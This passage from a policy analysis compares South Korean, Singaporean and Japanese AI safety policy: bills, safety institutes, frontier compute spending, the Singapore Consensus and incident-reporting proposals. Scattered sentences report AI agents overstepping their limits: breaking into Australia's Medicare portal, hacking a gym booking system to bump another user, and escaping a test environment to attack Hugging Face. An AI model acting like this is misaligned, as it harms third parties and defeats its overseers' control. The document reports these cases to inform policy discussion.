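- Kim Hyun's bill would make companies define in advance what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Chae Hyun-il's would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI.
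- Kim Sung-won's would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

The others included bills on training data, on labels for AI-generated content, on AI that assigns work to employees and on protecting children.

Kim Sung-won's bill comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Its sponsors argued that current law had only general rules for high-impact AI and no proper system for dangerous models, which suggests they considered the existing duties for high-performance AI inadequate. Designation could also cover models that fall below a computing threshold, such as a small one trained specifically to hack. But the bill came from the conservative opposition and had ten sponsors, the legal minimum, so it is weak evidence of what most of parliament thinks.

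On 7 August, two of the nine bills were in a period of public notice and the other seven were with the science committee. The number of bills was not unusual. The AI council counted 477 bills mentioning AI that members had introduced over about 29 months, or roughly 16 a month. The shocks of 2026 probably explain the subject of Kim Sung-won's bill better than they explain the number of bills.

On 6 November, the council adopted principles for all future AI legislation, which complicated the bill's prospects. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that the government will amend existing laws before writing new ones, and will clarify companies' duties rather than add to them. That counts against new obligations for developers. But defence and national security lie outside the AI Basic Act, and the council wants a separate law for them, which could include a power to designate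 dangerous models. The council also promised quick legislation if AI misuse becomes a real danger to people's lives or basic rights and existing law can't deal with it.

### The seminar of 1 October

The president's AI council held a seminar on 1 October to discuss the American lab leaders' call to slow down. Ha Jung-woo, its vice chairman, accepted that AI had become more dangerous but argued that South Korea had to develop safe frontier AI to become one of the world's top three AI powers and an irreplaceable part of the global supply chain. According to 전자신문's summary, the council planned to keep building models while improving testing and control even faster.

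Kim Sung-hoon, the chief executive of Upstage, made the most explicit case against slowing down. According to iNews24, he said that AI was moving beyond superintelligence to systems that evolve by themselves. He argued that if South Korea slowed down alone, its gap with the big American companies would become permanent and it would depend on them more. He said the country should therefore acquire self-evolving AI first, and only then consider pacing and safeguards in line with the rest of the world.

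Kim's argument about acting alone is sound but limited, and others trying to catch up reason the same way. His company was also one of three still competing for government chips. The weak point in his plan is that safeguards come after AI that improves itself, which is what most worries the people calling for a slowdown. This order assumes that developers will still be able to add safeguards at that point.

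Two other speakers were more worried about safety. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the Act's categories were not enough to manage frontier AI, because its abilities are so general and hard to predict. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted South Korea to be able to assess and control models independently while working with other countries. Neither proposal requires Korean companies to build their models more slowly.

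A few weeks earlier, 정 (2026) had called this combination "safe acceleration" in *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*. One reason was that the ability to test and control AI might become a new basis for market competition.

### The frontier project

The day after the seminar, the second vice minister of science, Ryu Je-myung, described the 4.7 trillion won project to reporters. According to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026), the government plans to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won on training data. The government will take shares in return, perhaps through a special company, and private investors must match its funding. The project is due to start in March 2027 and aims to compete with the best Chinese open models.

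The sum is more than 20 times the initial budget of the national foundation model project, which will continue but focus on models for particular industries. In August the best Korean model in that contest scored 47 on the performance index, against 63 for the leading American model. That put it at about 75 percent of the frontier, below the target of 95 percent.

Bae told parliament that the frontier project would help with cybersecurity threats and with problems humanity had not been able to solve (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University objected that the older project had also set out to build a frontier model, and that the frontier would have moved again by the time the new project finished. If he is right about the original aim, South Korea already had this ambition before the shocks of 2026 made it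 much more expensive.

### Checking the explanations against the dates

Middle-power diplomacy best explains the events of 2024. The government knew about the Seoul summit half a year ahead, announced the institute there and opened it six months later, with a list of hazards that matched the summit's. Diplomacy explains later events less well. It predicts that interest would fade after the summit, but the institute went on testing models and publishing reports in 2025 and early 2026, when South Korea had no summit to prepare for. The country also did not sign the September call or the Paris Declaration, though both offered a chance to gain influence. An institute with staff and a legal mandate may keep working whether or not it still serves the purpose for which a president founded it.

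The proximity explanation fits South Korea poorly, because the institute and the Act came before the state's big push to build models. Korean companies were already building large language models in 2024 but were far from the frontier. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* reports that Stanford will raise its count of notable Korean models for 2025 from five to eight after the ministry asked it to check again. South Korea ranked third in the world either way, so the correction doesn't help the proximity explanation, though it does show how much the government cares about the ranking.

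Effective altruist funding played no visible part in this sequence. The state set up the institute inside a government-funded research organisation, and the British government provided some of the outside expertise. In May 2026 the British embassy in Seoul hosted an event on the second International AI Safety Report, organised by Britain's institute and a Korean state think tank, according to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026).

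The events of 2026 fit a mixture of exposure and catch-up economics. Mythos appeared in April, the American order came in June, and by 20 July Bae was asking other ministries for money to buy 10,000 advanced GPUs. Ha cited the order as a reason to keep the ability to build frontier models in South Korea. This fits the exposure explanation, but that explanation's prediction about lost access was partly based on South Korea's reaction, so the reaction can't confirm it. Catch-up economics is better supported because it predicts in advance that a follower will accept testing and reject limits on its own models, and it also fits a law whose strictest duties applied to no one.

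The catch-up explanation predicts that followers will accept rules when their rivals do, but South Korea brought its law into force a year after the United States had repealed its own order and while Japan had no penalties. A defender could answer that the law's grace period and $20,300 fine are not much of a handicap.

### Was there a cultural change?

Between 2023 and 2026, South Korea set up an institute, passed a law and then started a frontier project, but nothing changed in Korean tradition that would explain these steps. The presidency passed from conservatives to their main rivals during this period, and the policy stayed much the same.

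The public mood did change over one AI problem, deepfakes. In 2024 Koreans learned that Telegram users had been making sexually explicit deepfakes, mostly of underage girls. That same year, parliament made it a crime even to view such images. The AI Basic Act, which relies on small fines, also requires labels on deepfakes. Korean legislators can evidently act quickly and harshly when the victims are local and identifiable, which fits the exposure explanation. It also fits the cultural claim that people in some Asian countries respond to concrete cases rather than abstract arguments, but parliaments everywhere find it easier to legislate for identifiable victims.

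The moderate cultural explanation makes one correct prediction, that officials will move quickly once a senior leader speaks. Yoon spoke in May and the institute opened in November. But Britain and the United States also set up institutes soon after their leaders announced them, so the speed may have nothing to do with Korean deference. The Act's emphasis on guidance before punishment resembles Japan's approach, but complaints from start-ups explain it at least as well. A cultural account that groups the two countries together would also have to explain why only South Korea chose a binding law.

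### Concern, strategy or both

South Korean officials are probably both worried about AI and ambitious to build it, and the two motives have rarely conflicted so far. Testing methods help Korean companies sell abroad, a security model protects ministries and gives domestic developers work, and the Act's duties for high-performance AI have not burdened anyone. Ha could therefore say that AI had become more dangerous without giving up any part of the plan to build it.

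The task force on superintelligence, which the council approved in November, is similarly ambiguous. It reports directly to Ha and has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan for an age of superintelligence. These could include tests for loss of control or deal only with chips and data centres. Another task force, on cyber resilience, has a more specific assignment. It has until March 2027 to prepare a way of checking AI security and at least three scenarios for failure and recovery at AI data centres.

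The frontier project could bring the two motives into conflict. At the speed of the B200s in the earlier example, 10,000 chips would reach the Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about four months, and Vera Rubin chips are faster. The project could therefore produce the first Korean model large enough for the safety duties to apply, perhaps before the end of 2027. The grace period may have ended by then, but the maximum fine is less than a tenth of what the government has budgeted for each GPU.

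The government would then be regulating a model it partly owned. It would also lose its excuse for testing models only after release, because it can make early access for the safety institute a condition of its investment without passing a new law. If the institute found that the model could help someone attack a power grid, ministers would have to decide whether to delay a product that had cost taxpayers 4.7 trillion won.

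## Singapore and Japan compared

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries should consider a treaty on AI safeguards and perhaps a new institution. Japan has given its AI safety institute more money than Singapore has, but in 2026 it mostly left such proposals to others. Both are rich states with a safety institute and no leading frontier lab, so these traits can't explain why they differed on such proposals.

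The comparison can count against an explanation that wrongly predicts which country would say more about catastrophic risk. It can't establish that another explanation is right, because the two countries differ in many other ways. Japan has about 20 times as many people. Singapore's government works in English, so foreign researchers can join its projects without a translator. Singapore's trade is worth about three times its annual output, while Japan's is worth less than half of its output. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and Josephine Teo has run its digital policy since 2021, whereas Japan had three prime ministers between September 2024 and October 2025. Japan also has a defence treaty with the United States and a seat in the G7, and Singapore has neither.

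### From fairness tools to loss of control

Singapore first focused on responsible AI, much as Japan did. In 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates the digital industry, launched AI Verify, a toolkit for checking qualities such as fairness and explainability. A year later IMDA set up a foundation to develop the toolkit, with Microsoft, Google and IBM among its leading members. Through the foundation, IMDA and Microsoft worked on testing ordinary products rather than preventing catastrophe.

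The next tools were for language models. TechNode Global reported the launch of Project Moonshot, which combines standard tests with red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). In another project, more than 50 people from nine countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four models, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

Singapore's safety institute still does a lot of this kind of work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes tests of safeguards in different languages, of data leaks by AI agents and of people's emotional dependence on AI. Singapore would look a lot like Japan if we judged it only by its institute's own tests.

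The change came mainly through research meetings. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to the organisers' account, *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The meeting produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. A month later, *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) described the city-state as a neutral hub for this work while other governments' attention shifted between AI's opportunities and its risks.

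*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July after a second meeting in May, expresses more alarm. It warns that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years, and that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos could soon spread through models anyone can download. It adds a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand attacks and failures that are not prevented.

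Its priorities for loss of control include clear red lines for dangerous abilities and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The second problem is new in practice because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. A person may therefore see a reassuring report without being able to tell whether the system that wrote it is reliable.

But the Consensus is not a statement of Singapore's policy. Its three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, and only two of its seven writing coordinators worked for IMDA. The contributors gave their own views, and they left policy research out of the report. Singapore's government showed that it wanted this discussion by hosting them, though it may not have shared every concern in the text.

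### Whether outside groups came first

An early proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, written years before Singapore had a safety institute, argued for making the city a hub for reducing AI risk. Its author estimated that a thriving hub would cut the risk by 16 percent. The estimate combined three scenarios:

- a 20 percent chance that the most transformative AI is built mainly in Asia, where a hub would cut the risk by 30 percent;
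- a 40 percent chance that it is built elsewhere but Asian awareness still matters, where a hub would cut the risk by 20 percent;
- a 40 percent chance that neither is true, where a hub would cut the risk by 5 percent.

The weighted average is 6 + 8 + 2 = 16 percent. The author stressed that the inputs were guesses, so the number is weak evidence of a hub's value. The proposal is more useful for its explanation of how a hub would have influence. The hub would attract Singaporeans who had left to work on AI risk abroad, and they would persuade the government to take the danger seriously sooner. The government might then lead work on international treaties.

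Singapore did eventually suggest a treaty, but the order of events was different.

| Date | Singapore's government | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Launches AI Verify and funds a Digital Trust Centre | |
| December 2023 | Holds its first international conference on AI | |
| May 2024 | Makes the trust centre its safety institute | |
| October 2024 | | OpenAI starts hiring for a Singapore office |
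| April 2025 | Hosts the first scientific exchange | FAR.AI holds a workshop three days earlier |
| 2025 | | A donor fund recommends $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub |
| May 2026 | Hosts the second exchange | OpenAI commits to an applied AI lab |
| July 2026 | Publishes the second Consensus | FAR.AI opens an office |

Singapore's government had a testing programme and a safety institute before any of the large outside commitments in the table. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, is the clearest case of an organisation that followed. In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), it said it had already been building relationships with IMDA, the Cyber Security Agency and the National University of Singapore. Its first announced project with IMDA is about how chatbots persuade people, especially vulnerable users, a topic closer to responsible AI than to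 loss of control.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. So money linked to effective altruism reached Singapore, but after the government had shown interest. Commercial interest also played a part. The Economic Development Board, which tries to attract foreign investment, published FAR.AI's press release on its website.

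The Singapore AI Safety Hub provides shared offices and events for people in the field. Speakers at its launch party came from FAR.AI and four other groups. One speaker, Clement Neo, later contributed to the 2026 Consensus. In an undated job advert, the hub sought a founding director to turn it into a centre for research and policy advice. The hub may have helped officials find experts, but there is no sign that it prompted the government's first steps.

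Networks mattered more than money. The forum proposal named Brian Tse as the kind of person expected to raise awareness in Asia. Tse now runs Concordia AI and sits on the steering committee of the Consensus. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is listed as a contributor. People from this community therefore supplied many of the ideas about catastrophic risk, while the government supplied the venue, most of the secretariat and an official audience.

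Singapore was also lucky in 2025 because ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, was in the city that week. Many of the researchers the government wanted were already in town, and FAR.AI held its *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* the day before ICLR began.

### Singapore's proposals in autumn 2026

Singapore's statements became much stronger within a year. In 2025 Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that AI could help with peacekeeping and humanitarian work but needed guardrails, according to a United Nations summary. On 26 September 2026 he warned of loss of control of autonomous systems, weapons of mass destruction in the hands of rogue actors, and political and economic disruption.

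According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), Balakrishnan wanted countries to "explore all options", including such a convention. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and usually leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set technical standards, and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example. The agency can also send inspectors, but he was describing its work on standards, so the comparison doesn't mean he wanted inspections of AI labs.

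He also said it was too late to call for a halt, because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. A day earlier, he had told an audience in New York that loss of control was "a very real risk" and that even an AI system's creator could not promise an absolutely reliable kill switch, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). He added that he didn't believe in just putting the brakes on AI.

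In Singapore, members of parliament had been asking about AI attacks for months. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), answered questions about Mythos in May. When another member asked in August about OpenAI models that had carried out attacks by themselves, the ministry referred back to its May answer. After Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal, at least three members filed questions for the October sitting, according to AsiaOne's *Cannot wait for others to tell us* (2026).

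Teo replied that the government was looking at stronger protections as AI became more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). No Singaporean agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised agent. *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) quotes another minister, Tan Kiat How, as saying that existing rules covered AI agents and that the government was reviewing how to adapt them. The review could lead to new legal duties or only to more guidance.

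On 13 October K Shanmugam, the minister who coordinates national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. He asked for immediate transparency about incidents and early warning of threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). He acknowledged Singapore's weak position, saying that countries now depended on these companies and had to work with them. He also compared the best AI hacking tools to powerful weapons and saw good reasons to limit who could use them. Singapore could lose access under such limits, though he may have expected it to be among the trusted users.

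The next day IMDA announced three measures, described in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). One is a guide to testing AI agents on every action they take in a task instead of only the result. One agent, for example, had booked a gym class by hacking the booking system and removing someone else from the waiting list. The other measures are an accreditation scheme for testing companies, with five firms so far, and a task force on AI attacks against telecoms and media companies. The task force expects to publish guidelines in the first half of 2027.

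Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most detailed international proposal on 28 October, at the online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted. He wanted a group of countries to test a shared system for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation, as AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports. The countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then exchange reports securely and look for practical problems before considering a larger system. The pilot would include near misses, which current reporting rules may not cover. Teo had made the aviation comparison in September, in CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026).

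Aviation is a good model partly because airlines and pilots report problems that nobody else would see. American pilots have a reason to be honest because they can often avoid a penalty by reporting a mistake to a confidential system run by NASA. Wong's proposal doesn't yet include an equivalent for AI companies. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, so a system that linked only governments couldn't have warned Singapore any sooner. The pilot scheme will need either the companies' cooperation, which Shanmugam was asking for, or laws that require them to report.

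### What Japan's institute has published and planned

Japan's institute has mostly written guidance. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another on red-teaming. The evaluation guide covers ten subjects, including fairness, privacy, explainability and data quality. Another is high-risk use, so the guide can address serious harm, but a company could follow most of it without considering loss of control.

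Japan's institute has also worked with Singapore's. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at Global AI Action Summit* describes a joint report from February 2025 on whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Yuma Kurihara, who works at Japan's institute, contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

Its plans, which include tests for weapons-related misuse, are more ambitious than its publications. A Tokyo company has a contract with the institute and the Cabinet Office to build an environment for evaluating frontier models and to prepare a framework for testing Mythos-class models safely. This information comes from an engineer at the company, who knows the work directly but also has a stake in it.

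Testing such a model is dangerous because testers may ask it to break into computers. They need imitation targets on a closed network, a record of the model's actions that it can't alter, and a way to stop it immediately. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) mentions an OpenAI agent that broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

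Even a perfect test environment is of little use without a model to test. Japan has a formal arrangement with Anthropic, but the US government showed in June that it could cut foreigners off from the company's best models. Japan will have moved well beyond guidance if its institute tests a Mythos-class model and publishes even part of the result.

Japan's government has also done more since September. The ruling party questioned an Anthropic co-founder about AI cyberattacks, a new council took up the review of the AI Promotion Act, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi named loss of control as a security challenge. Japan then signed the Paris Declaration, whose list of signatories did not include Singapore. Taken alone, the signatures that week would suggest that Japan was more concerned than Singapore.

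### Does Japan lack a strategy or money?

The same engineer argued on the forum LessWrong in 2026 that Japan's main problem is the lack of a "field strategy". The engineer uses the term to mean choosing a research speciality that fits the country's needs, defending it with good work, presenting it abroad and changing it as the technology changes. In the engineer's view, Singapore chose the testing and verification of AI, and talented people now have a reason to go there. The engineer argues that Japan has no such speciality, so more money would change nothing.

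The engineer had worked with officials at the institute and the Cabinet Office for about two months. The engineer also teaches AI safety, volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI and sympathises with effective altruism. This background gives the engineer a good view of the problem, but also reasons to want Japan to do more. In addition, a company that builds evaluation systems could benefit if Japan chose to specialise in evaluation.

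The best evidence for the argument is that Japan's institute has far more money than before, yet its proposed benchmarks have no category for loss of control. Singapore became a centre for discussing such risks while its safety hub had only a small grant.

There is also good evidence against this argument. Japan's plan for the institute sets staffing targets and names frontier tests, and the engineer's own contract is part of that work. The engineer complained that members of the institute don't appear on panels at major events, but Kurihara's contribution to the Consensus shows that the institute isn't isolated. The argument also makes Singapore look more agile than it was, because its work on verification in 2026 mostly continued its work on testing tools, which began in 2022.

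The effects of money and strategy are still hard to separate because most of Japan's funding is new. If the engineer is right, the larger institute will produce more guides and general benchmarks. If the problem was a lack of money and staff, the institute should start testing frontier models as it hires people, even without a new national strategy. It plans to reach 100 staff by fiscal 2028, and by then it should be reasonably clear which explanation is right.

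### The same demand for evidence

Singapore's statements are more vivid than Japan's, but statements require little of a government. The table applies the earlier standards for costly commitments to both countries.

| Commitment | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Money | S$50 million (about US$39 million) from 2022 for digital trust in general | ¥8.8 billion (about US$56 million) for the institute, whose plans include weapons-related tests |
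| Binding duties for catastrophic risk | None; safeguards under review | None; AI Promotion Act under review |
| Mandatory testing | None; a voluntary guide and accredited testers | None; guides and a planned test environment |
| Friction | Suggested a UN convention four days after President Trump rejected international AI governance | Signed a text that large American companies also signed |

Japan has committed more money to AI safety, although it also has far more people, and neither country is known to have set aside funds for loss of control alone. Singapore has been slightly more willing to disagree with Washington, but its suggestion that countries explore a convention was mild, and Türkiye's president made a similar call at the same meeting.

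Singapore also has commercial reasons to promote safety. Tan Kiat How said in September that the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value, instead of trying to accumulate AI capacity. He compared this to Singapore's success as a financial centre, where foreign companies do business because they trust the rules. Teo told the scientific exchange in May that Singapore wanted to be a trusted AI hub, according to Indiplomacy. In November Jasmin Lau, a third minister from the same ministry, presented work on safeguards for AI agents as a way to support their wider use, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

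Singapore's concern about catastrophic risk may be sincere even if it also has a commercial interest in promoting AI safety. But trust in AI agents that buy things is worth money to Singapore whether or not anyone fears catastrophe, so the testing guide and the accreditation scheme are weak evidence of that fear. Balakrishnan's remarks on loss of control are better evidence, because Singapore could have promoted trustworthy AI without telling investors that nobody can guarantee a working kill switch.

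### How the explanations do

Proximity to frontier labs is a poor explanation for Singapore's early moves, because Japan has closer ties to those labs. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo and its second in Singapore, according to The Star's *OpenAI starts hiring in Singapore for second Asia office* (2024). Japan also has the formal arrangement with Anthropic. Singapore has more AI researchers per person, which supports the proximity explanation a little. But the closest thing it has to a frontier lab is an applied AI lab that OpenAI promised in May 2026, too late to explain those early moves. The plan includes about 200 jobs in the city within a few years and more than S$300 million in spending, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Open First Applied AI Lab Outside US in Singapore* (2026).

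Exposure explains the timing of Singapore's October questions, which followed the Australian breach. It doesn't explain why Singapore and Japan responded differently, because the same news was available in Japan and neither country had disclosed a similar attack of its own.

Effective-altruist money doesn't explain why Singapore's work began either, but the networks around that money shaped some of its content, since their members helped write the Consensus. Japan also had people from these networks, but most were unpaid, and its institute couldn't easily support them. The contrast suggests that a government can make up for scarce donor money by inviting people whom donors already fund elsewhere.

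The catch-up explanation fits both countries well. Japan wants a powerful AI industry of its own, while Tan said that Singapore shouldn't compete on capacity. Rules for frontier developers would therefore burden Singapore less, so it has been freer to propose them. This also helps explain why Singapore doesn't want a halt. A country that earns money by using and hosting foreign models loses business if the models stop improving, but gains if customers trust them more.

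Diplomacy best explains which forums each country works through. Japan can work through the G7, as it did with the Hiroshima process. Singapore isn't a member, and small states have more influence where every country has a vote. Balakrishnan made this argument in October, saying that a few powerful states and companies must not monopolise the rules (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*).

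Singapore has helped write international rules on other subjects for decades. Its diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the final stage of the talks that produced the 1982 law of the sea convention, and another Singaporean, Rena Lee, led the negotiations on the 2023 High Seas Treaty. It would probably have offered to help write AI rules even if it were only moderately worried about AI. Singapore's interest in international rules explains the timing less well, because that interest hardly changed between its mild speech in 2025 and its much more alarmed one in 2026.

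Culture adds little to the explanation here. The same minister gave both of those speeches, so a stable Singaporean tradition can't account for the change. Japan's supposed preference for guidance and consultation doesn't distinguish the countries either, since Singapore has also relied on voluntary guides and a review. Takaichi's order to expand Japan's institute did come before the institute's new plan, which fits the idea that Japanese officials waited for a senior leader. But Singapore's agencies also work to their ministers' priorities, so sontaku isn't needed to explain the timing.

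Language is a more plausible explanation, though it is as much practical as cultural. Working in English made it easier for Singapore to host the Consensus and recruit its authors. But language alone can't explain the difference, because India's government also works largely in English and put much less emphasis on catastrophic risk.

Singapore will soon have a chance to show how far its concern goes. OpenAI is bringing jobs and money to the city, and Shanmugam has asked the company for early warning of incidents. If OpenAI is slow to provide it, the government could require reporting by law, though doing so would put an investment it worked hard to win at some risk.
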